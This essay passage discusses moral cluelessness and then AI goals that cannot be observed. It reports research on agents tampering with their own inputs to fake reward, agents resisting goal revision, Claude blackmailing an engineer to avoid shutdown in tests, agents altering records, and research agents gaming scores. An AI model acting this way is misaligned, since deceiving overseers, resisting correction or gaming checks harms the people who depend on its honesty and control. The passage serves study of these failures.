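With high stakes, a small advantage is enough. Suppose that launching will turn out either 1,000 better than staying or 1,000 worse, and that a backer's hunches about such questions are right 51% of the time. If she has a hunch that launching is better, its expected advantage is

0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20.

The writer Gregory Lewis argues that people have some advantage over chance in judging which acts do more good. They forecast difficult geopolitical questions better than chance, and the two tasks seem similar.

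DiGiovanni accepts short-range forecasting as weak evidence for people's hunches, but he weighs it against the biases in what occurs to them and the possibility that the mechanisms they have missed are quite unlike the ones they know. Suppose that, once the backer allows for all this, her accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 45% to 55%. The expected advantage then ranges from −100 to 100. She could guess where in that range her accuracy falls, but the same doubt applies to that guess.

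Tetlock and colleagues found that expertise improved long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, which gives some support to each side. Predicting whether a country will build a bomb is also a far narrower task than predicting whether the bomb will make the whole future better or worse.

Chappell defends best guesses with a principle he calls value correlation. It holds that an act that looks good in the short run is more likely than not to be good in the long run, because people who are alive, healthy and free tend to do useful things. This treats short-run value as a surrogate for total value, though nobody has the data on later outcomes needed to test it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and historians could check the principle over a century or two. Its weakness is that an agent usually has to consider more than one short-run effect. If saving a child is good for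 the child and bad for farmed animals, the principle supports both an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast.

### Cases that seem obvious

Chappell's main objection is that DiGiovanni's conclusion is more likely to be false than the premises are to be true. The conclusion implies that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer peace to starting a nuclear war. He compares DiGiovanni to a sceptic about the external world, whose view nobody needs to accept even though nobody can refute it.

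One of Richard Chappell's readers imagined an "Anti-Richard", who agrees with Chappell about all the considerations but judges that a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the survivors would be wiser. The reader asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can show someone that the past is a guide to the future. He said people have to look at the claims themselves and decide which is more credible.

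DiGiovanni answers that people can't see an act's total value directly. That value consists of the act's consequences, so a belief about the total can be no better supported than beliefs about the consequences. He agrees that people should prefer peace, all things considered. He denies only that their reason can be a comparison of the total consequences, a separate claim that opponents may confuse with the first. This makes his conclusion much less shocking, although many people who oppose nuclear war think the harm it does to the world as a whole is one of their reasons.

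In a discussion thread, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, one participant raised a milder case. He compared giving 10% of his income to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, with spending it on a holiday, and couldn't think of any reasonable probability distribution on which the holiday was better for the world. Another replied that the money might increase animal farming or slightly speed up dangerous technologies. The first participant thought such effects far too unlikely to matter. Someone in the same thread asked DiGiovanni whether he had ever done anything that he had impartial reason to prefer to an alternative, and he said he thought not.

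Chappell also complains that the claim of cluelessness closes off inquiry because it implies that nobody could ever form a reasonable view. But DiGiovanni thinks that people are probably clueless now about every pair of acts. He thinks they might be able to compare some of them with far more evidence and better theories, though he expects this to be very hard.

### Trading in a circle

Incomparable preferences seem to leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose a backer finds launching and staying at home incomparable, and holds a contract to launch the ship with the extra medicine chest. A dealer offers to swap it for a contract to spend the money at home, and she may accept because she has no preference against the swap. The dealer then offers to swap that for a contract to launch without the chest. She may accept again, which leaves her with a contract worse than her original on every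 distribution.

Johan Gustafsson developed arguments of this kind in 2022. DiGiovanni replies that these arguments assume a rational agent's choice depends only on the options still ahead of her. Without that assumption, a backer who remembers the medicine chest can refuse the second exchange. Two agents with the same beliefs, values and options may then have to act differently because of what they once owned. Some people will find that odd, but it seems less bad than inventing a ranking. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the backer should rank the two acts somehow, and she could prefer either one.

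Chappell borrows a different argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In Hare's example, an Alpine holiday and a beach holiday are good in such different ways that you can't compare them, even when one comes with an extra $20. Someone puts the tickets at random into two bags and adds $20 to the bag on the right. You should take the right-hand bag, even though you know you would have no preference if you saw the tickets. Hare concludes that you needn't defer to a better-informed version of yourself.

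The example is convincing, but it barely weakens DiGiovanni's first premise if the idealised self has only your evidence and so can't see into the bags either. Each bag has the same chance of containing each ticket, so the extra $20 makes the right-hand bag better however you value the holidays. The backers can't use this reasoning, because their two options are not random draws from the same pair of futures.

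### Setting effects aside

Another response, called bracketing, is to ignore the effects one is clueless about and decide by the rest. It appeals to common sense, and it usually favours helping people now over trying to shape the distant future. Chappell argues similarly that Lenman's unforeseeable effects give us no reason either way, so they don't count against the reasons we can see. He admits that this is less straightforward when someone can see conflicting considerations but can't weigh them.

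DiGiovanni objects that the result can depend on how an agent groups the effects. Suppose the launch clearly does 20 units of good to the settlers and 30 units of harm to the animals they will farm, while its effect on the new planet's wildlife could be anything from −500 to 500. A backer who puts all the animals in one group gets a total between −530 and 470. She sets that group aside, counts the settlers' 20 and launches. If she instead groups the settlers with the wildlife, their total is between −480 and 520. She sets that group aside, counts the 30 units of harm to the farm animals and doesn't launch.

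In an essay that shared second prize in the competition, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially proposes comparing acts by their effects on individuals instead of groups. In the "bottom-up" version, an agent considers each person separately, ignores everyone for whom she can't tell which act is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In the "top-down" version, she looks for the largest group for which the total effect is clear. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, published the judges' comments on this and the other winning essays.

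The two can conflict. Suppose an act costs Ann 1, gives Bo an amount *u*, and gives Cy 5 − *u*, where *u* could be anything between −50 and 50. Nobody can say whether the act is good for Bo, or whether it is good for Cy, so the bottom-up method counts only Ann and rejects it. But the three effects always add up to

−1 + *u* + (5 − *u*) = 4,

so the top-down method accepts it. The essay's defence is that altruistic reasons come from individuals, and only Ann has a clear complaint. DiGiovanni, who was one of the judges, said that the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version.

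Counting individuals prevents us from drawing groups as we like, but we are still clueless. DiGiovanni points out that a donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how the benefits and harms balance. Mogensen, another judge, doubted that there is one correct way to match individuals across different futures. This would be especially difficult for the backers, because the settlers' descendants will exist only if the ship leaves, and it is disputed whether bringing someone into existence benefits them.

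### Coin tosses and matters of degree

Elliott Thornley's essay won first prize out of the 76 in the competition. Thornley accepts the idea of a set of distributions and tries to show that it still leads to some impartial preferences. Suppose there is room on the ship for one more crate. Lime will save 100 settlers if the new planet's soil is acid, sulphur will save 100 if it isn't, and blankets will save one person either way. The backers know so little about the soil that their set includes distributions on which it is almost certainly acid and others on which it almost certainly isn't.

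| Crate | Lives saved if P(acid) = 0.5% | Lives saved if P(acid) = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lime | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Sulphur | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Blankets | 1 | 1 |
| Lime or sulphur, by coin toss | 50 | 50 |

Neither lime nor sulphur beats blankets on every distribution, so DiGiovanni's rule gives no preference between blankets and either of them. But tossing a coin between lime and sulphur saves 50 people on average whatever the soil is like, so the backers have an impartial reason to prefer the toss to the blankets. Under standard assumptions, if an act isn't best on any distribution, some random mixture of other acts beats it on all of them, which is an impartial reason to prefer the mixture. Thornley suggests choosing an act that is the single best on some distribution.

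This is a serious challenge to the claim that no impartial preference is ever reasonable, but it is less helpful in practice. An act can be the best on one distribution and disastrous on another, and Clifton, the third judge, was unwilling to let such weak support override other moral considerations. The acts to avoid are also hard to identify. Thornley argues that a $5 donation can't be the best choice, because nothing could show that it does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. But if a cent makes no difference, $5 is as good as either amount, and no mixture has to be better.

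Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected to the rule itself. If a thousand distributions favour an act and one opposes it, DiGiovanni's rule gives the same answer as if they were evenly divided. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees, and offers one possible measure, which divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If launching is worth between −40 and 100 and staying is worth between 0 and 40, the midpoints are 30 and 20 and the half-widths are 70 and 20, so the preference for launching has a strength of

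(30 − 20) / (70 + 20) ≈ 0.11.

The complaint about the rule is a good one, but Clifton pointed out a serious flaw in this measure. An event that neither choice affects can change which choice it favours. Suppose that on three distributions launching is worth 0, 0 and 9, while staying is worth 4 on each. The midpoints are 4.5 and 4, which slightly favours launching. Now add a distant event that will happen either way, worth 10 on the first distribution and nothing on the others. Launching becomes 10, 0 and 9, with a midpoint of 5, and staying becomes 14, 4 and 4, with a midpoint of 9, so the measure now favours staying. Clifton also doubted that anyone could estimate the ends of the ranges accurately enough to use the measure.

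In the shortlisted essay *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) challenges the idea that unawareness can't be measured. West models unawareness as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply, and argues that an agent can then estimate how much she is missing. This model suits a backer who has all the relevant reports but hasn't finished reading them. It is less clear that it suits one whose reports omit something nobody has discovered.

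The judges said that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is not strong evidence that the argument withstood the criticism, since one judge wrote the argument and another contributed to it.

### What the argument leaves standing

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to impartial altruism and to other values with a similarly wide scope. He says that rules such as avoiding dishonesty, and virtues such as compassion, can still guide people who are clueless about the total effects of their acts. A backer who promised the crew a sound hull has a reason to provide one, regardless of the ship's eventual effects on the galaxy.

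Limited aims also survive, including many that nobody will be able to check. The dying mother wants her children to have the money, and she doesn't need to know what their great-grandchildren will do to the climate. A backer who wants the settlers to be happy can rely on her engine tests and habitats, and her 60% estimate is as reasonable as before. Her uncertainty grows as she includes more generations, but her aim doesn't require her to evaluate everything else the launch will cause.

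She can no longer defend that aim by saying that the world as a whole will be better if the money goes to the settlers and not to the poor at home. She could still tell a critic that she cares about the settlers or has made them promises. But a backer who chose them only because she thought everyone's happiness counted equally, and that the ship would produce the most of it, has no answer unless one of the replies to DiGiovanni succeeds.

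## Can a machine pursue a goal whose success it cannot observe?

The colony ship's backers could build a machine to choose the ship's design, crew and cargo. They would want it to pursue the settlers' happiness, but they couldn't reward it for making the settlers happy, because no report from the colony would ever arrive. They could instead reward it for something observable, such as high morale in a test habitat, or define its goal in terms of what it believes about the colony. These two kinds of machine would behave very differently.

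### The delusion box

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts and learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally intelligent agent of this kind would do if it could tamper with its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses that runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can leave its observations unchanged or replace them.

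Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the agent averages 0.5 per step without the box. It isn't sure that the box exists and gives this a probability *P*. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least *P* per step, because a working box can show it a reward of 1 every time. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most

*P* × 0.5 + (1 − *P*) × 1,

even on the generous assumption that it would earn the full reward in a world with no box. Using the box is better once *P* is above two thirds. An agent that explores its surroundings can become almost certain that the box exists, and from then on it will show itself perfect rewards.

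Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks a particular observation, such as the sight of a thriving colony, and values it half as much for every step it has to wait. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can produce the same sight in one, the agent should try the box even if it gives the box only a 1 in 500 chance of existing. An agent that aims to predict its observations would program the box to show it something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn much from a program it wrote itself.

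These agents are all working as designed. All except the knowledge-seeker get as much utility from a false observation as from a true one, like the backer who cares only about her own experience. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can also alter the agent's program, a reward-seeking agent with a box will, under reasonable conditions, behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward as long as it exists. A machine that the backers rewarded for morale readings might therefore protect itself and its readings, and neglect the crew.

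### A goal defined over a model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard found an alternative by thinking about his dogs. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he explains that although the dogs are out of sight, his mental model of the house leads him to believe they are resting in the kitchen and to judge that they are reasonably happy. Because he wants to look after them, he also has a reason to avoid being deceived about them.

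An agent can do the same in two steps. It learns a model of the world from its acts and observations, and then calculates utility from the states of that model:

*u*(*h*) = Σ_*z* P(*z* | *h*) *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and *z* is one possible history of the parts of the world it can't see. The result is an expected value, like the one the backers originally calculated for the launch. A machine could use this calculation to choose the better ship without ever hearing from it. Showing itself pictures of happy settlers wouldn't raise the expected value, because the calculation would account for where the pictures came from.

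Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which such an agent keeps its sensors clear. The world has three variables, which we can picture as switches:

- The first switch is on if exactly one of the other two was on a step earlier, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite.
- The second switch copies the first, one step late.
- The third switch copies the second, one step late.

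The agent sees the first and third switches but not the second. After learning these rules in a training period, it scores a point each time its guess matches the second switch. It can also block its sensors and make them show anything.

Hibbard calculates that the agent will guess correctly 99% of the time with clear sensors and 50% of the time with blocked ones, so it keeps them clear. (His rules seem to allow the agent to be right every time, because the second switch always repeats the first switch's last position, which the agent has just seen.) An agent with blocked sensors could rely on its memory for a while, but it would miss the random changes, so its accuracy would fall to about 66% after a hundred steps and to 50% in the long run.

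This result depends on the randomness. If the 1% were zero, an agent that had learned the rules and the positions of the switches could predict them forever. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains no utility from further observation. It then has no reason to keep its sensors clear, and would block them if that saved a little power. He replies that our universe is fundamentally random.

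That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because even in a random world, information that can't change an agent's decisions is worthless to it. After the last launch, the backers' machine could reasonably switch off its receiver. More worryingly, a machine that wrongly believed its model was complete would also stop observing, and would then have no way to discover its mistake. Hibbard accepts that errors in the model can be disastrous, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself.

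The second switch is also easier to know about than the colony, because the third switch copies it and the agent can check each guess one step later. Its score doesn't depend on this check, but the agent needed such evidence to learn the rules. The backers' machine would have to learn its rules from habitats and old settlements, and it could know no better than the backers whether those rules hold for the colony.

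### Matching the goal to the model

Hibbard's agent learns its model after its designers have written its goal, so they have to describe the variable they mean instead of naming it. In the example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits the second switch. A description needs to fit exactly one thing in the model, but Hibbard notes that it may fit nothing or several things. If it fits nothing, the agent fails or has to keep learning until it finds a match. He thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, such as "John Smith is healthy".

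"The settlers are happy" is a harder goal. The machine might learn from the test habitats that contentment and reluctance to complain both predict what people say about their lives. Both fit the backers' description fairly well. If the two nearly always went together in the habitats, the machine might treat them as one thing and choose a crew of people who never complain.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the related doubt that a model-based agent may be prone to a kind of wishful thinking, even if it never tampers with its sensors. A machine cannot track every particle, so it has to simplify, and it learns which simplifications are useful by how well they serve its goals. Petersen thinks there is a fine line between learning a simplification that helps to achieve a goal and learning one that makes the goal look achieved.

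Philosophers have long discussed a similar puzzle about a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or it may have been after small dark moving things, in which case it made no mistake. Petersen, following Daniel Dennett, thinks there may be no definite answer for a simple frog. But if the frog also needed to sense warmth and smell before it snapped, and looked for a better pond when it kept getting metal balls, it would be more plausible that it was after flies.

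Petersen suggests building a machine's goals from many simple signals. Yudkowsky has warned that a machine that aims only at the sight of smiles might cover the world with tiny smiling faces. A machine that has to reconcile smiles with laughter, contented sighs, what people say about themselves, brain scans and the absence of coercion may come to treat happiness as the one thing that underlies them all. Petersen admits that the right mixture would be hard to find and that, with a very powerful machine, there might be no chance to correct the first error.

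More signals rule out more wrong goals, but people can only choose signals they know how to recognise. "Happy" and "happy by every test that people thought of" will match in every case the designers use, so the machine could still confuse the two. The confusion would matter most where nobody applies the tests.

Even a good match may not last, because the machine will revise its model and may then find that the description fits something else. Hibbard points out that an agent may try to prevent such revisions. A future in which it pursues a corrected goal can score lower on its present utility function than one in which it keeps the mistaken goal.

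### Getting a machine to report what it knows

The backers could reduce the risk by asking the machine what it expects to happen to the settlers. It may know far more about this than they do, but they need a way to tell whether its answers are honest. In 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's model of the vault may then show that the diamond is gone, while the owners see nothing wrong. The owners want to train the system to report whether the diamond is still there, and they can train it on cases where they know the answer.

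Two different ways of answering would get every training case right. The system could report what its model contains, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would conclude. These methods give different answers only when the person is mistaken, and the owners can't include such cases in the training because they don't know the right answers. However many training cases the system gets right, the owners can't tell from its answers which method it has learned.

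Reporting its own model and predicting people's conclusions are two methods a system could use that both fit everything anyone can check, just as physics with and without the rule that things vanish at the horizon both do. Simplicity favoured the physics without the rule, but here it might favour either method. The first needs a way to translate the system's model into terms people use, and the second needs a model of people. Nobody knows in general which takes the shorter program. Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through a series of proposed training methods and described cases in which each could fail.

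The difficulty doesn't apply to every question, since the backers can ask the machine about engines and then run the engines to check its answers. They would also learn something by catching it in a lie. But they want to rely on it after contact is lost, when they will have only its answers to similar questions nearer home.

### Whether a machine can learn its final values

A machine with the wrong goal might be able to learn a better one. Petersen discusses an argument, with roots in Aristotle and David Hume, that no system could learn better final values, the things it values for their own sake. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen more than its knights, but only because queens help to win games. It would give up a queen to win, and its final goal of winning never changed.

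The argument runs as follows:

1. Learning isn't just any change. A system that learns adjusts something in response to feedback.
2. Feedback measures error, so it needs a standard that says how things should be.
3. If a system adjusts a goal to meet a standard, it is treating the goal as a means of meeting that standard.
4. So the goal wasn't final after all, and the standard was.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that a system can have a fixed final goal and still have a lot to learn about what it is. For example, the backers could tell their machine to do whatever they have written in a sealed envelope. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the envelope asks for the settlers' comfort and a 30% chance that it asks for their freedom. One plan scores 90 for comfort and 10 for freedom, and another scores 60 and 70. The first is worth

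0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66

and the second

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63.

If a backer's remark then makes the two possibilities seem equally likely, the first plan is worth 50 and the second 65, so the machine switches to the second. As Bostrom writes, "Learning does not change the goal," but the machine now acts quite differently.

Bostrom accepts the argument's conclusion, but his reply makes it much less troubling, since a vague enough final goal leaves almost everything else open to correction. Such a goal also creates a new danger, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing". Just as a person who can't reach some grapes may decide she never wanted them, a machine unsure of its goal may drift towards the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy.

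Petersen's own answer is that people often learn what they want by making a vague aim more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, may always have wanted to be happy and then learned that generosity would make him happier than money. On this view, a system adjusts its goals and beliefs together until they fit as well as possible, much as people do to reach reflective equilibrium. But Petersen concedes that overall fit could then be called the system's one fixed final goal, so this answer doesn't refute the argument either.

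A better objection is that the third step assumes the standard belongs to the system. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting it according to a measure of error they have chosen, but the network need not have that measure as a goal. Evolution shaped human desires in a similar way. People enjoy eating, having sex and caring for children because enjoying these things helped their ancestors reproduce, but few people treat reproduction as the purpose of everything they do. Feedback can therefore shape a final goal without becoming a deeper goal which that final goal serves.

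The argument shows at most that an agent needs some standard of its own to judge its final goals. It doesn't show that training can't give a machine new goals. But since the goal and the training standard can differ, a trained machine may have a goal that agrees with the standard wherever its trainers checked and disagrees elsewhere.

### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Researchers can't directly measure how well a system does on a task that nobody can check, but they can train it on one kind of task and test it on another kind whose answers they have withheld. Athey and colleagues did something similar when they set aside the late results from Riverside. Recent experiments of this kind have had some striking successes.

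*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often one version, Claude Sonnet 4, would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several sets of training examples, measuring their size in tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process.

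| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful acts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

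In the last set of examples, a person asks for advice and the AI only answers, yet training on them changed what Claude did when it had to act for itself. They worked as well as the closest imitation of the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. They also produced the best overall score in a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour. Training on imitations of the tests improved that score much less, which means it could have hidden a problem without solving it.

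In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. They also trained a smaller model on similar documents, and its improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning.

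These results show that good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but not that it carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. If anything, it carried over from an uncheckable task to a checkable one. No automatic check can determine whether advice about an ethical dilemma is good, but a test can record whether a model sends a blackmail message.

Without an automatic check, the researchers had to rely on other models' judgement, and the results depended heavily on which judgement they used. They first tried selecting examples with the model that normally scores Claude's answers during training. This worked even worse than the method that left harmful acts at 15%, apparently because that model was a poor judge of such dilemmas. To produce the advice, they gave Claude the relevant part of its principles and had it rewrite each answer. Without this step, harmful acts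 rose from about 1% to 19%. So judgement can replace an automatic check, but here the researchers could tell good judgement from bad only because they had tests to score the results.

The tests also cover only a small part of what can go wrong. In a follow-up that simulated other workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. Improvement on the tests may also not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the original tests after Anthropic trained it on imitations of them. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike that training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own.

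### Machines that do research

Another way to study the difference is to compare how well AI systems do research when they can and can't measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude agents ten faults to reduce in small AI models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour and received a score based on several public tests. The score was the share of the possible improvement, from the untrained model's result to a perfect one, that the method achieved.

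The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. They also improved results for all ten faults on a further test that the agents never saw, and improved results on models up to 4.7 times as large. For the seven faults on which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, who could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

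When the agents worked on only one test, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. This supports Petersen's idea that several different signals specify a goal better than one. The agents also sometimes pursued the score instead of the aim. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier result. They warn that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

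A different project came closer to that kind of problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This imitates a future in which people have to train machines that know more than they do. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached a score of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. A score of 0 would mean that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 that it did as well as a strong model trained on the true answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on the true answers is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.97 means that the strong model trained on the weak one's judgements is right about 79.4% of the time.

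The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a machine to go beyond what its supervisors can check. But the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the true answers, which they kept out of the strong model's training. On a problem whose answers nobody has, they could still use the methods the agents found, but they couldn't measure whether those methods worked.

Machines have done much worse at judging research than at improving a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. It kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and estimates that a human expert would agree with the resulting choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, chance alone could move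 the 60% figure by about ten points either way.

The test may underestimate both the experts and the model, since each might have chosen better with more time. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that the model had used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web.

Baig and colleagues argue that automating safety research will require models that are good at tasks like choosing between research proposals, where success is hard to verify. Developers could train models on experts' choices, and the scores would probably rise. But those choices record which proposals the experts preferred, not which would have worked. A model that matched the experts every time might have learned to recognise good research, or only to predict the experts' choices. These two abilities would lead to different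 choices only where the experts were wrong.
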